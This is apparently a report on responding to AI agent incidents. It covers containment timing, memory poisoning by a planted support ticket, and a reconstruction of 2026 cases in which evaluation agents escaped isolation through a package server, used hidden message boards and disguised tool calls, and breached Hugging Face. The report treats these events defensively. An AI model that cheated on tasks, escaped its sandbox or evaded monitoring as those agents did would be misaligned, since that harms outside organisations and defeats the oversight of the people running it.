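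### A timed example

In the theft from Birch, a rule held the support agent's email at 10:14:09. Suppose the storage service accepts any signed token until it expires, and the last storage token was issued at 9:50 and expires at 10:50. The other three services check with the issuer on every request. The token times are invented.

| Time | Event | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 10:14:09 | The rule holds the email and sends an alert | |
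| 10:14:10 | Software blocks the agent's calls and freezes the ticket queue | 1 second |
| 10:19 | The person on duty answers and starts the stop procedure | 5 minutes |
| 10:20 | The issuer revokes all four tokens, and three services refuse theirs | 1 minute |
| 10:21 | The firewall cuts the server's outbound connections | 1 minute |
| 10:23 | The network team isolates the server | 2 minutes |
| 10:35 | Staff finish copying its memory, disk and saved notes | 12 minutes |
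| 10:50 | The storage token expires | 15 minutes |
| 10:51 | Test requests with all four tokens fail | 1 minute |

The company confirms containment almost 37 minutes after the alarm. The longest step is waiting for the storage token to expire, which takes 30 minutes from revocation and overlaps with the other work. If someone had obtained a new token just before 10:20, the wait could have lasted until 11:20. With 15-minute tokens, it would have ended by 10:35.

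During the wait, the person on duty can watch the storage log. The software has blocked the agent since 10:14:10, so any later read with the agent's token means someone else has a copy of the token. In that case, the storage provider may have to close the whole service to the company's agents, even though this would also stop harmless work.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun define time to contain as the time from the start of an incident to its containment, including the time before the alarm. They recommend measuring it in drills, for example by timing how long it takes to stop an agent sent into a harmless endless loop, and reporting the slowest results as well as the median. A drill that ends when the agent's process stops would leave out the longest step in this example.

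### One stop button or several levels of restriction

Podala Narasimha combines several containment steps in one action that staff have rehearsed. The action removes the agent's identity, stops all its running copies, applies a restrictive network rule to it, and ends its sessions at the gateway, a checkpoint that all its tool calls pass through. The agent doesn't hold the tools' credentials, so once the gateway refuses its identity, the agent can't use the tools even if its process is still running.

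This design assumes that an attacker controls the agent completely, so it doesn't rely on the agent to cooperate. But it works only if the agent has no route around the gateway. At PocketOS, the agent bypassed the intended tools by using a token from a file. Shutting down every running copy of the agent can also erase evidence, so the company should save the agent's state before that step. The paper reports no measurements of how quickly or reliably the stop works.

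Dehghantanha and Homayoun suggest reducing an agent's freedom in stages. After a suspicious event, the software can pause the tools that change things and limit the agent to simulating its next actions. It can also require a person's approval, send the agent's answers to a moderator, revoke short-lived credentials and restrict network access. These steps leave the session intact for investigators.

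These less disruptive measures suit weak alarms, but an agent that can still read may continue to collect data, and a tired reviewer may approve the email that sends it out. If the company confirms that a token was misused, it should go straight to the full stop.

Podala Narasimha also uses automatic limits for agents that go wrong without an attacker. In one of his examples, an agent keeps restarting a program when the real problem is a faulty database. A circuit breaker stops the agent after a set number of failed repairs and passes the problem to a person.

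### When the agent carries out its own repair

*AIR* puts incident response inside the agent's working loop. Each rule is written in ordinary language and has a trigger, a condition to check, and a repair. One rule runs whenever the agent runs code. It checks for a copy of a sensitive file in an unprotected folder and, if it finds one, has the agent delete it and look for others. After the repair, the agent has to abandon its original task.

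The researchers tested this with GPT-5 in three kinds of agent, on tasks designed to cause harm. Many tasks caused no incident, because the agent refused or wasn't capable enough. Adding up the paper's results by category gives these totals:

| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Harm repaired | New rule would prevent a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs code | 567 | 542 (96 per cent) | 122 of 122 repairable incidents | 535 (94 per cent) |
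| Does simulated household tasks | 143 | 143 (100 per cent) | 134 (94 per cent) | 138 (97 per cent) |
| Uses a web browser | 47 | 44 (94 per cent) | 43 (91 per cent) | 43 (91 per cent) |

The first row's repair score leaves out 445 incidents, 78 per cent of the total, because the researchers judged that kind of harm irreversible. A deletion like the one at PocketOS would fall into this group, since the check runs after the tool call and the system could only try to prevent the next deletion.

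Checking and repairing took about 17 seconds on average for the code agent, 31 for the household agent and 38 for the browser agent. The agent waits during the check, so a suitable rule could have stopped the theft from Birch between the out-of-scope read and the email. On harmless work, the checks lengthened household tasks by 44 per cent and browser tasks by 40 per cent.

The system raised no false alarms on 85 harmless tasks. With so few tasks, the true rate could be as high as about 3.5 per cent, or about 175 false alarms in the support agent's 5,000 daily runs. The browser agent failed 27 of its 35 harmless tasks for reasons unrelated to false alarms, so those 27 tasks may not have fully tested the rules.

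Without the written repair instructions, the household agent's repair rate fell from 92 to 81 per cent and the browser agent's from 98 to 77 per cent. The 98 per cent figure seems to leave out three incidents that the system missed, and counting them gives the 91 per cent in the table.

The new rules also reduced repeat incidents. Over three runs of the same 100 code tasks, incidents fell from 54 to 6 to none. The household agent's incidents fell from 67 to 5 to 2. These tests show that the agent can learn to avoid incidents it has already caused, which is easier than recognising a new kind.

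*AIR* assumes that the agent will judge its own actions honestly and then make the repair. The paper acknowledges this dependence on the agent's reasoning and suggests passing uncertain cases to a person, but a hijacked agent may be confident and wrong. The tests included phishing pages and emails, but no attackers who knew the rules and wrote text to defeat them.

Containment also revokes the tokens the agent needs to make the repair. After a simple mistake, the company can let the agent clean up under a narrow rule. If the company suspects hijacking, it should stop the agent from outside and have staff, or separate software with its own identity, make the repair.

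### Finding what can restart the problem

Many agents save information for later tasks, such as notes on customers, summaries of old conversations, or skills (instructions or programs saved for reuse). They also send messages to other agents. A planted instruction can remain in any of these after the session in which it arrived has ended.

Suppose the support agent reads a customer's ticket on 20 October that falsely claims an outside address belongs to an approved auditor. The agent saves the claim as a note. A later run includes the note in a weekly summary, and another run uses the summary to write a skill for handling export faults. The skill includes an instruction to send the auditor a copy of related files. The agent then sends the skill to the billing agent. If staff delete only the ticket, both agents may still send files to the attacker.

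*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveys 683 papers related to agents that change their own stored information. It found much more work on controlling what agents save and use than on repairing everything derived from a harmful item. Recovery has to deal with every place where a harmful instruction could become active again, whereas demonstrating an attack takes only one successful route. Stored information can also become harmful without an attacker, for instance if an agent turns one customer's preference into a rule for all customers.

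Investigators can follow the planted text forward through the logs:

1. Mark the original ticket as affected.
2. Find every run that read an affected item.
3. Mark everything those runs saved or sent.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no new items appear.

In the example, the first pass finds the note, the second the summary, the third the skill and the message that carried it, and the fourth the billing agent's copy. Staff should pause the billing agent as soon as they find the message, without waiting for the search to finish. A text search for the original wording could miss everything after the note, because each run may have reworded the idea.

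The search depends on records of what each run read and saved. Podala Narasimha recommends recording which user, tool and session produced each memory entry, and how much the company trusts it. He also recommends having someone review text from untrusted sources before the agent can save it permanently, and using a memory store that can be restored to an earlier state.

A search can also be too wide. If most of the support agent's 5,000 daily runs read the weekly summary, nearly everything the agent has saved since then becomes suspect. Returning the memory to its state just before the 20 October ticket may be quicker, but it removes two weeks of useful notes. Staff can keep a locked copy of the removed entries and restore the ones they have checked. They also have to remove the ticket from the queue.

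The agent may have left other things behind, such as a scheduled job, a new access token or an email forwarding rule. Deleting its memory won't remove these. They should appear in the services' own logs, and staff can also look for them by comparing each service's current settings with a copy from before the incident.

### Restoring the data

Staff first need to use the services' logs to list every file and record the agent changed. They can undo some changes directly and reverse others by restoring backups. Neither method helps if someone outside the company has already received Birch's log. The company may then have to notify people, which the next section discusses.

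Restoring a whole database to an earlier time also removes legitimate changes made since. When PocketOS restored its three-month-old copy, newer customers still had payment records but no accounts in the restored database. A company can reduce this loss by restoring to a separate system first and copying back only the damaged records.

Restoring a system can also bring the attack back, because a backup from after 20 October may contain the planted ticket or an account the intruder created. Staff should check the restored copy for both before connecting it. They can find data the restore missed by comparing the number of records and a sample of their contents with an independent source, such as payment records.

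### Checks before the agent starts again

Before switching the support agent back on, the company should check that:

- requests with the old tokens fail, and the new tokens open only what the current list allows;
- an isolated copy of the agent, given the planted ticket and invented customer files, no longer tries to send them out;
- the same test still passes when the copy uses the repaired memory, and again when it receives a reworded ticket;
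- test calls appear in the log, and the rule still holds a forbidden email;
- the stop procedure works on the new set-up, including the wait for tokens to expire.

If the isolated agent still tries to send the files, the cause remains, even if the rule catches the email. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend keeping such a test permanently and repeating it after changes. They also suggest that an agent check its policies, tool limits, network rules and logging each time it starts, and save a signed record of the versions in use. Software outside the agent should do both, for the same reason that the agent shouldn't write its own log.

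The agent can then return in stages. At first it may only read tickets and draft answers, which a person checks and sends. Next, it can send answers to the customer who wrote the ticket. Podala Narasimha ties each approval to one exact tool call and gives it an expiry time, so the agent can't use an approval for one email to send another.

The rarer the fault the company wants to catch, the longer each stage should last. If one run in 100 still goes wrong, 300 runs have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one failure. The support agent completes 300 runs in about an hour and a half, although people will take much longer to review the drafts. An instruction that takes effect only for a particular customer or on a particular date could still go unnoticed in all 300, so the company needs to keep the tighter alarms on after the trial ends.

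## Checking the practice against the agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI restarted a group of agents too early. On 5 July its staff found that agents in a security test had taken control of one of its servers. The staff rebuilt the server and resumed the tests on 7 July. Six minutes after midnight UTC, agents were on the public internet again, and that weekend they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

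This is the best documented of six cases from 2026 in which an agent did something unauthorised to an outside organisation. No attacker directed the agents in any of them. To the organisation running the agent, each case was an agent exceeding its task, but to the affected organisation it could look just like an attack.

| Incident | Start | Discovery | Who discovered it | Containment | Notification | Known harm |
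|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11 July | Apparently 13 July | Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut access on 13 July; OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July | Hugging Face told the public on 16 July; OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July | Agents ran code on 41 server processes, copied four private code repositories and opened five customer datasets |
| Breaches during Anthropic's evaluations | April | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Anthropic told the public on 30 July | Agents breached three organisations; a malicious package ran on 15 systems |
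| Australian Medicare portal | June | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | OpenAI told Australia 84 days after the access | Unauthorised access, extent unknown |
| Google's Gemini test | May | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Google confirmed it after about four months | Gemini breached three companies |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | About 28 September | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | One invented tip; its effect on police work is unknown |
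| WorkOS | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | An agent entered an internal sales application; data taken unknown |

The delays for Medicare, Gemini and the police tip come from TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by an executive of the security company Mitiga. The dates for Anthropic come from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). "Unknown" means the detail is missing from both of these articles and from Help Net Security's account of WorkOS. The companies may have published it elsewhere.

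### How the agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. The company had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it intended each agent to work in isolation. The agents could fetch software only from an internal package server.

Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three work for METR and Redwood Research, non-profits that study AI risk. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat. They left each other messages on the package server, found a flaw in it, and used that flaw to reach the internet. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

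The agents used credentials that Hugging Face's customers had accidentally exposed. They then uploaded a dataset that made Hugging Face's servers reveal their own credentials and later run the agents' commands.

Dubach records in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that both companies corrected parts of their early accounts. The times below come from OpenAI's later technical report, except the date Hugging Face cut access, which comes from Dubach.

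| Time (UTC) | Event | Who noticed at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents use the package server to reach the internet | An OpenAI team saw forbidden internet access and messages between agents |
| 27 June | Agents scan OpenAI's research network | OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert; on-call staff let the test continue |
| 5 July | Staff investigate the failed server and find that agents had administrator control | OpenAI |
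| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt server | No known alert |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server reveals its credentials | No known alert |
| 11 July, 05:04 | Agents share those credentials with each other | No known alert |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their first command at Hugging Face | No known alert |
| 12 July, by about 05:00 | Agents have administrator-level access to several groups of servers | No known alert |
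| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts the agents' access | Hugging Face |
| 19 July, 12:03 | Agents make unusual requests involving identities at OpenAI | OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the tests | OpenAI |
| 20 July | The companies match their evidence | Both |

The 15-minute limit suggested earlier would have expired at 04:53 on 11 July, before the agents shared the credentials. Even a response ten hours later would have come before their first command. These times show how long Hugging Face had to act, but it may not have been able to detect the agents that early, because one odd file request might not have justified an alarm.

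### What Hugging Face's monitoring caught

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company uses language models to sort its security alerts, and that a combination of signals revealed the intrusion. The disclosure doesn't say when the first alert came. The agents entered on a Saturday, and Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend caused some delay.

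Hugging Face closed the entry route, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced the stolen credentials. It also used AI agents to analyse the log in hours, a job that would normally have taken days. The commercial models it tried first refused because the log was full of real attack commands. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on its own machines, which also avoided sending the stolen credentials outside the company. It advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need one.

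### Why OpenAI recognised its agents only on 20 July

OpenAI had at least three earlier chances to stop the agents, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes as missed warnings. On 27 June, two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face, responders correctly traced the network scan to ExploitGym and discovered that agents were using the package server to exchange messages. The on-call staff still advised that the test didn't need to stop.

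On 5 July OpenAI took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw they had used. However, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board or understand its importance. Agents found a different flaw in the rebuilt server and set up a new message board on 8 July.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

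OpenAI finally found the source of the Hugging Face break-in through an alert about a separate attack. On 19 July, agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems, and investigators followed that activity to an account on an outside storage service, where they found Hugging Face credentials. They warned Hugging Face on 20 July and learned that it had already replaced two of the credentials. Hugging Face's investigators had come across the same storage account, along with the name of OpenAI's package server. Neither company had identified the source of the break-in from its own evidence, and without the separate attack, connecting their evidence might have taken much longer.

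OpenAI's response on 19 July was slow too. The first order to stop the tests came 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, broke out of their container and created an administrator account. The first of these came 2 hours and 40 minutes after the alert, so an automatic pause would probably have prevented all three.

Containment continued after the tests stopped. On 20 July staff removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages. OpenAI had shut down most of the research models involved by 23 July, then found and stopped another copy on 29 July.

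### Reconciling the dates and counts

Hugging Face counts about two and a half days of intrusion, starting when agents entered its production systems on 11 July. Other accounts of the same attack give four and a half days, from the first action Hugging Face's investigators could recover, at 02:28 on 9 July, to the last, at 14:14 on 13 July. skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes both times from the company's report. OpenAI's account starts earlier, on 8 July, when its agents reached the internet.

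Counts of the agents' actions vary more. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions both "tens of thousands" of actions and more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face's later report gives about 17,600. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists the daily totals:

| Date | Actions recovered |
|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 |
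| 10 July | 1,135 |
| 11 July | 7,677 |
| 12 July | 3,892 |
| 13 July | 1,130 |
| Total | 17,613 |

The agents spent the first two days preparing outside Hugging Face, so at most 12,699 of these actions took place after they entered its production systems. The real total could be higher than 17,613, because investigators can count only what they recover. METR's figure of 70,000 covers messages and files that agents sent to one another, so it doesn't conflict with either number.

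The sources also give different dates for the first contact between the companies. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, gives 16 July, but OpenAI's later report gives 17 July and is the better source for OpenAI's own email or call.

Accounts of the agents' aim also differ. Fortune (2026) reports that they were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues, who read the agents' messages and reasoning, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. Schneier (2026) reports in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* that the five customer datasets the agents opened seem to be connected with the test, which fits either explanation.

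### Delays of 72 and 84 days, and logs that last 90

The published delays start and stop at different points. The police tip went unnoticed for 72 days, so that figure measures time to discovery. The 84 days in the Medicare case run from access to notification, so they include any time OpenAI spent investigating after it found out. Google's four months end when it confirmed the breach. In the Hugging Face case, the victim took about two and a half days to find and cut off the agents, while the company running them took nine days to recognise them.

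An organisation that hasn't noticed an intrusion may have to rely on the agent's owner for a warning, and it may already be losing evidence when the warning arrives. If it keeps logs for R days and hears about the intrusion D days after it began, it has R − D days left to save the first day's records.

If logs are kept for 90 days, a warning 84 days after the intrusion began leaves six days before the earliest records are deleted. A team that spends a week working out whether the warning is genuine will lose the records of the first day of access, which are usually the most useful for finding how the intruder got in. A warning after 72 days would leave 18 days. After four months, the records of the first 30 days are gone, including everything the agent did if it needed only an afternoon.

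The company with the support agent should therefore stop automatic log deletion on the day it receives a warning, before it checks the details. It also needs to find out how long its storage and email providers keep their logs, and export those logs if the period is short.

A year of retention would leave about 245 days after a four-month delay. The support agent's tool-call records are small enough to keep that long, though the company may have to delete the full text of tickets and files sooner for privacy reasons. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* advises companies to reconcile evidence rules with privacy and deletion rules before an incident.

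### Incidents nobody found and costs nobody published

All of these delays come from incidents that somebody eventually discovered. TechRadar reports that four AI laboratories disclosed about 30 cases of unauthorised actions between July and October, and its article counts more than 80 from reports and other documents. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that many of the laboratories' researchers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred over the summer. The typical delay could be much longer than 84 days, because the incidents that take longest to discover haven't been found yet.

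Even the best documented case has gaps. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues checked, agents had successfully disguised tool calls as different commands, although only on a small scale. The investigators also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. They didn't check OpenAI's explanation for the delay because the company's response was outside the scope of their investigation. According to The Decoder, METR says a thorough outside inquiry would need complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to run the models involved.

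Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI appears to have published what the incident cost. One of the few public figures is the roughly $400,000 in free model usage that METR used in its investigation. Without the cost of lost work, rebuilt servers and replaced credentials, outsiders can't calculate how much an earlier response would have saved.

### The American practices of October 2026

Three US agencies (CISA, NIST and the NSA) issued joint guidance on 16 October 2026 under the title *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. It sets out ten voluntary practices, grouped into five stages, for incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced agents.

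| Stage | Practices | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Staff and organisational readiness | Narrow permissions, a monitored gateway to the network, drills |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring; 4. Testing and protecting the monitors | Watch the model, its software, the host and the network; place canaries |
| Respond | 5. Evidence; 6. Shutdown | Keep rejected tool calls; pause similar agents |
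| Recover | 7. Checking containment before a restart | Replay the incident against the new controls |
| Report | 8. Affected parties; 9. Government; 10. The public | Share timelines with victims; report near-misses |

The agencies write "super intelligence", or SI, for what most people call "artificial intelligence". A presidential order tells the executive branch to use the term in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The Russian technology site iXBT gives the order's number as 14434 in *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026). "SI agent" in the agencies' document means much the same as "AI agent" in this report, and doesn't imply that the agents are cleverer than people.

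An "SI control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and breaks the limits its operator set. A near-miss is an event that creates a foreseeable risk of such an incident. OpenAI's alert of 27 June would have counted as at least a near-miss.

A written shutdown policy, which the agencies recommend, might have led the on-call staff to stop the test that day. The replay recommended in practice 7 would have been less useful on 5 July, because it would have shown that OpenAI had closed the old route, but the agents got out by a new one. Looking for hidden communication channels, which is part of practice 6, addresses the problem more directly. One successful replay also proves little, because an AI system can behave differently under similar conditions. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that this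 issue came up at a NIST workshop in May.

The agencies also warn against relying only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. METR's president told Congress that laboratories rely almost entirely on AI monitoring because there is too much data for people to read. In the Hugging Face case, for example, one person spending ten seconds on each of the agents' 70,000 messages and files would need about 194 hours. People could still read a sample, and fixed limits on network access don't require anyone to read the messages.

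### Do the practices help the victims?

The TechRadar article criticises the practices mainly for being written for laboratories, when the organisations that the laboratories' agents broke into were not training or testing agents. It also objects that the list of things to monitor leaves out identity records, such as sign-ins, access tokens and the permissions granted to applications, which are often the only evidence a victim has. It further objects that the definition of a control incident excludes actions caused by prompt injection, because it treats an attacker's planted text as an instruction. Mitiga sells security services, so the author has a commercial interest in the subject.

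The agencies chose that audience deliberately. CISA says the practices are particularly for unreleased agents with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Prompt injection falls outside the new definition but is still a cybersecurity incident under the existing NIST guide. NIST also plans to update that guide and write separate guidance on autonomous agents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. This is a reasonable reply to the first and last objections.

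It doesn't answer the objection about identity records, because laboratories need those records too. The alert that exposed OpenAI's agents on 19 July was about unusual identity-related requests. Monitoring hosts and networks may catch some of the same activity, but the agencies could easily have added identity records to the list as a fifth item.

### Whom to tell, and how soon

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, distinguishes information sharing, a continuing exchange of safety knowledge, from incident reporting, a formal notice to an official body (*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, 2026). OpenAI was sharing information when it told the package server's developer about the first flaw on 6 July. That helped get the flaw fixed, but it did not warn Hugging Face that the agents had been getting out.

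Under the October practices, a laboratory should notify everyone whose systems its agents compromised or exploited, including the owners of systems the agents only passed through. It should meet its legal duties to report to the government, then volunteer details of control incidents and near-misses. It should follow with public disclosure as early as feasible.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion publicly within three days of cutting off the agents, and it also reported the intrusion to the police. After OpenAI came forward, it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw the police complaint, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face was right to report the break-in as an attack before it knew whose agents were responsible, because waiting to find out would have delayed the report by at least four days.

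If the support agent's email to a stranger had gone out, the company would have had to tell Birch which file the agent sent, when, and to what address. Birch would also have needed to know whether the file contained passwords, so it could replace them. Legal deadlines for this notice vary by country, so the company should look them up in advance.

The company should also ask its agent's vendor to put a notification deadline in the contract. Participants at the NIST workshop called for stronger terms of this kind. The company needs to give the vendor a contact address for these notices that somebody checks at weekends.

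### What an organisation should measure

Five numbers would make incidents easier to compare. The table applies them to the support agent's attempted theft from Birch and to OpenAI's response in July. The notification time and the false-alarm figure in the support agent's column are invented.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Support agent | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | First unauthorised action to first alarm | 2 seconds | 11½ days |
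| Time to decide | Alarm to first containing action | 1 second | 5½ hours |
| Time to contain | First unauthorised action to confirmed containment | 37 minutes | At least 12 days |
| Time to notify | First access to a party's data or systems to a notice that party can use | 4 hours | 9 days |
| Share of alarms that were real | Real alarms divided by all alarms investigated | 1 in 110 | Unknown |

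OpenAI's column counts from the internet access of 8 July to the alert of 19 July. If the count starts instead with the server takeover of 26 June, monitoring raised an alert within about a day. Staff understood much of what that alert meant but let the test continue. By this count, OpenAI detected the problem quickly but made a bad decision about how to respond. An organisation should therefore publish the start and end points it used and list any earlier alarms that staff dismissed.

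Averages can also mislead, because a team can improve them by recording many trivial incidents. The median and the slowest case are harder to improve this way. The number of incidents that outsiders discovered is also worth reporting, because it gives some idea of what the organisation's own monitoring misses.

### Testing the numbers with a drill

Real incidents are too rare to provide these numbers every year, but a drill can provide all of them except the share of real alarms. FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?* recommends recording how long each decision took, whether containment stopped the attacker, how the response affected the service, and whether partners received evidence they could use. In its example, the security team detects the attack but the analyst doesn't know who can approve disabling an account, a problem the team would miss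 if it counted the alert as a success.

The company could start with a tabletop exercise. In-Q-Tel (2026), a technology investor that works with US intelligence agencies, describes a 60-minute role-play about a fictional AI failure. This costs almost nothing and can reveal that two managers each think the other has authority over the database, but it can't reveal that a revoked token still works.

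The company needs a live drill for that. On a Saturday night, a tester submits a ticket telling the support agent to send a dummy file from the invented customer Cedar Ltd to an address the company controls. The person on duty doesn't know in advance. The company times the drill until both requests with each of the four old tokens fail and a colleague playing Cedar has received a notice and explained what they would do with it.

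A second drill tests the logs. The person on duty gets a mock message from an agent vendor saying that one of the vendor's agents read a customer's folder 84 days ago. The team must stop the deletion of logs and find that day's records at every service. If the records exist but nobody can find them within six days, a company that keeps logs for 90 days would have failed in a case like the Medicare one.

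Passing a few drills is weak evidence that a team will detect real attacks. A team that detects ten planted tickets out of ten could have a true detection rate as low as 74 per cent, because a team with that rate would detect all ten about one time in 20. Testers also tend to plant attacks that the team has prepared for. OpenAI's monitoring covered the old route out of the package server, and the agents found another within two days of the rebuild.
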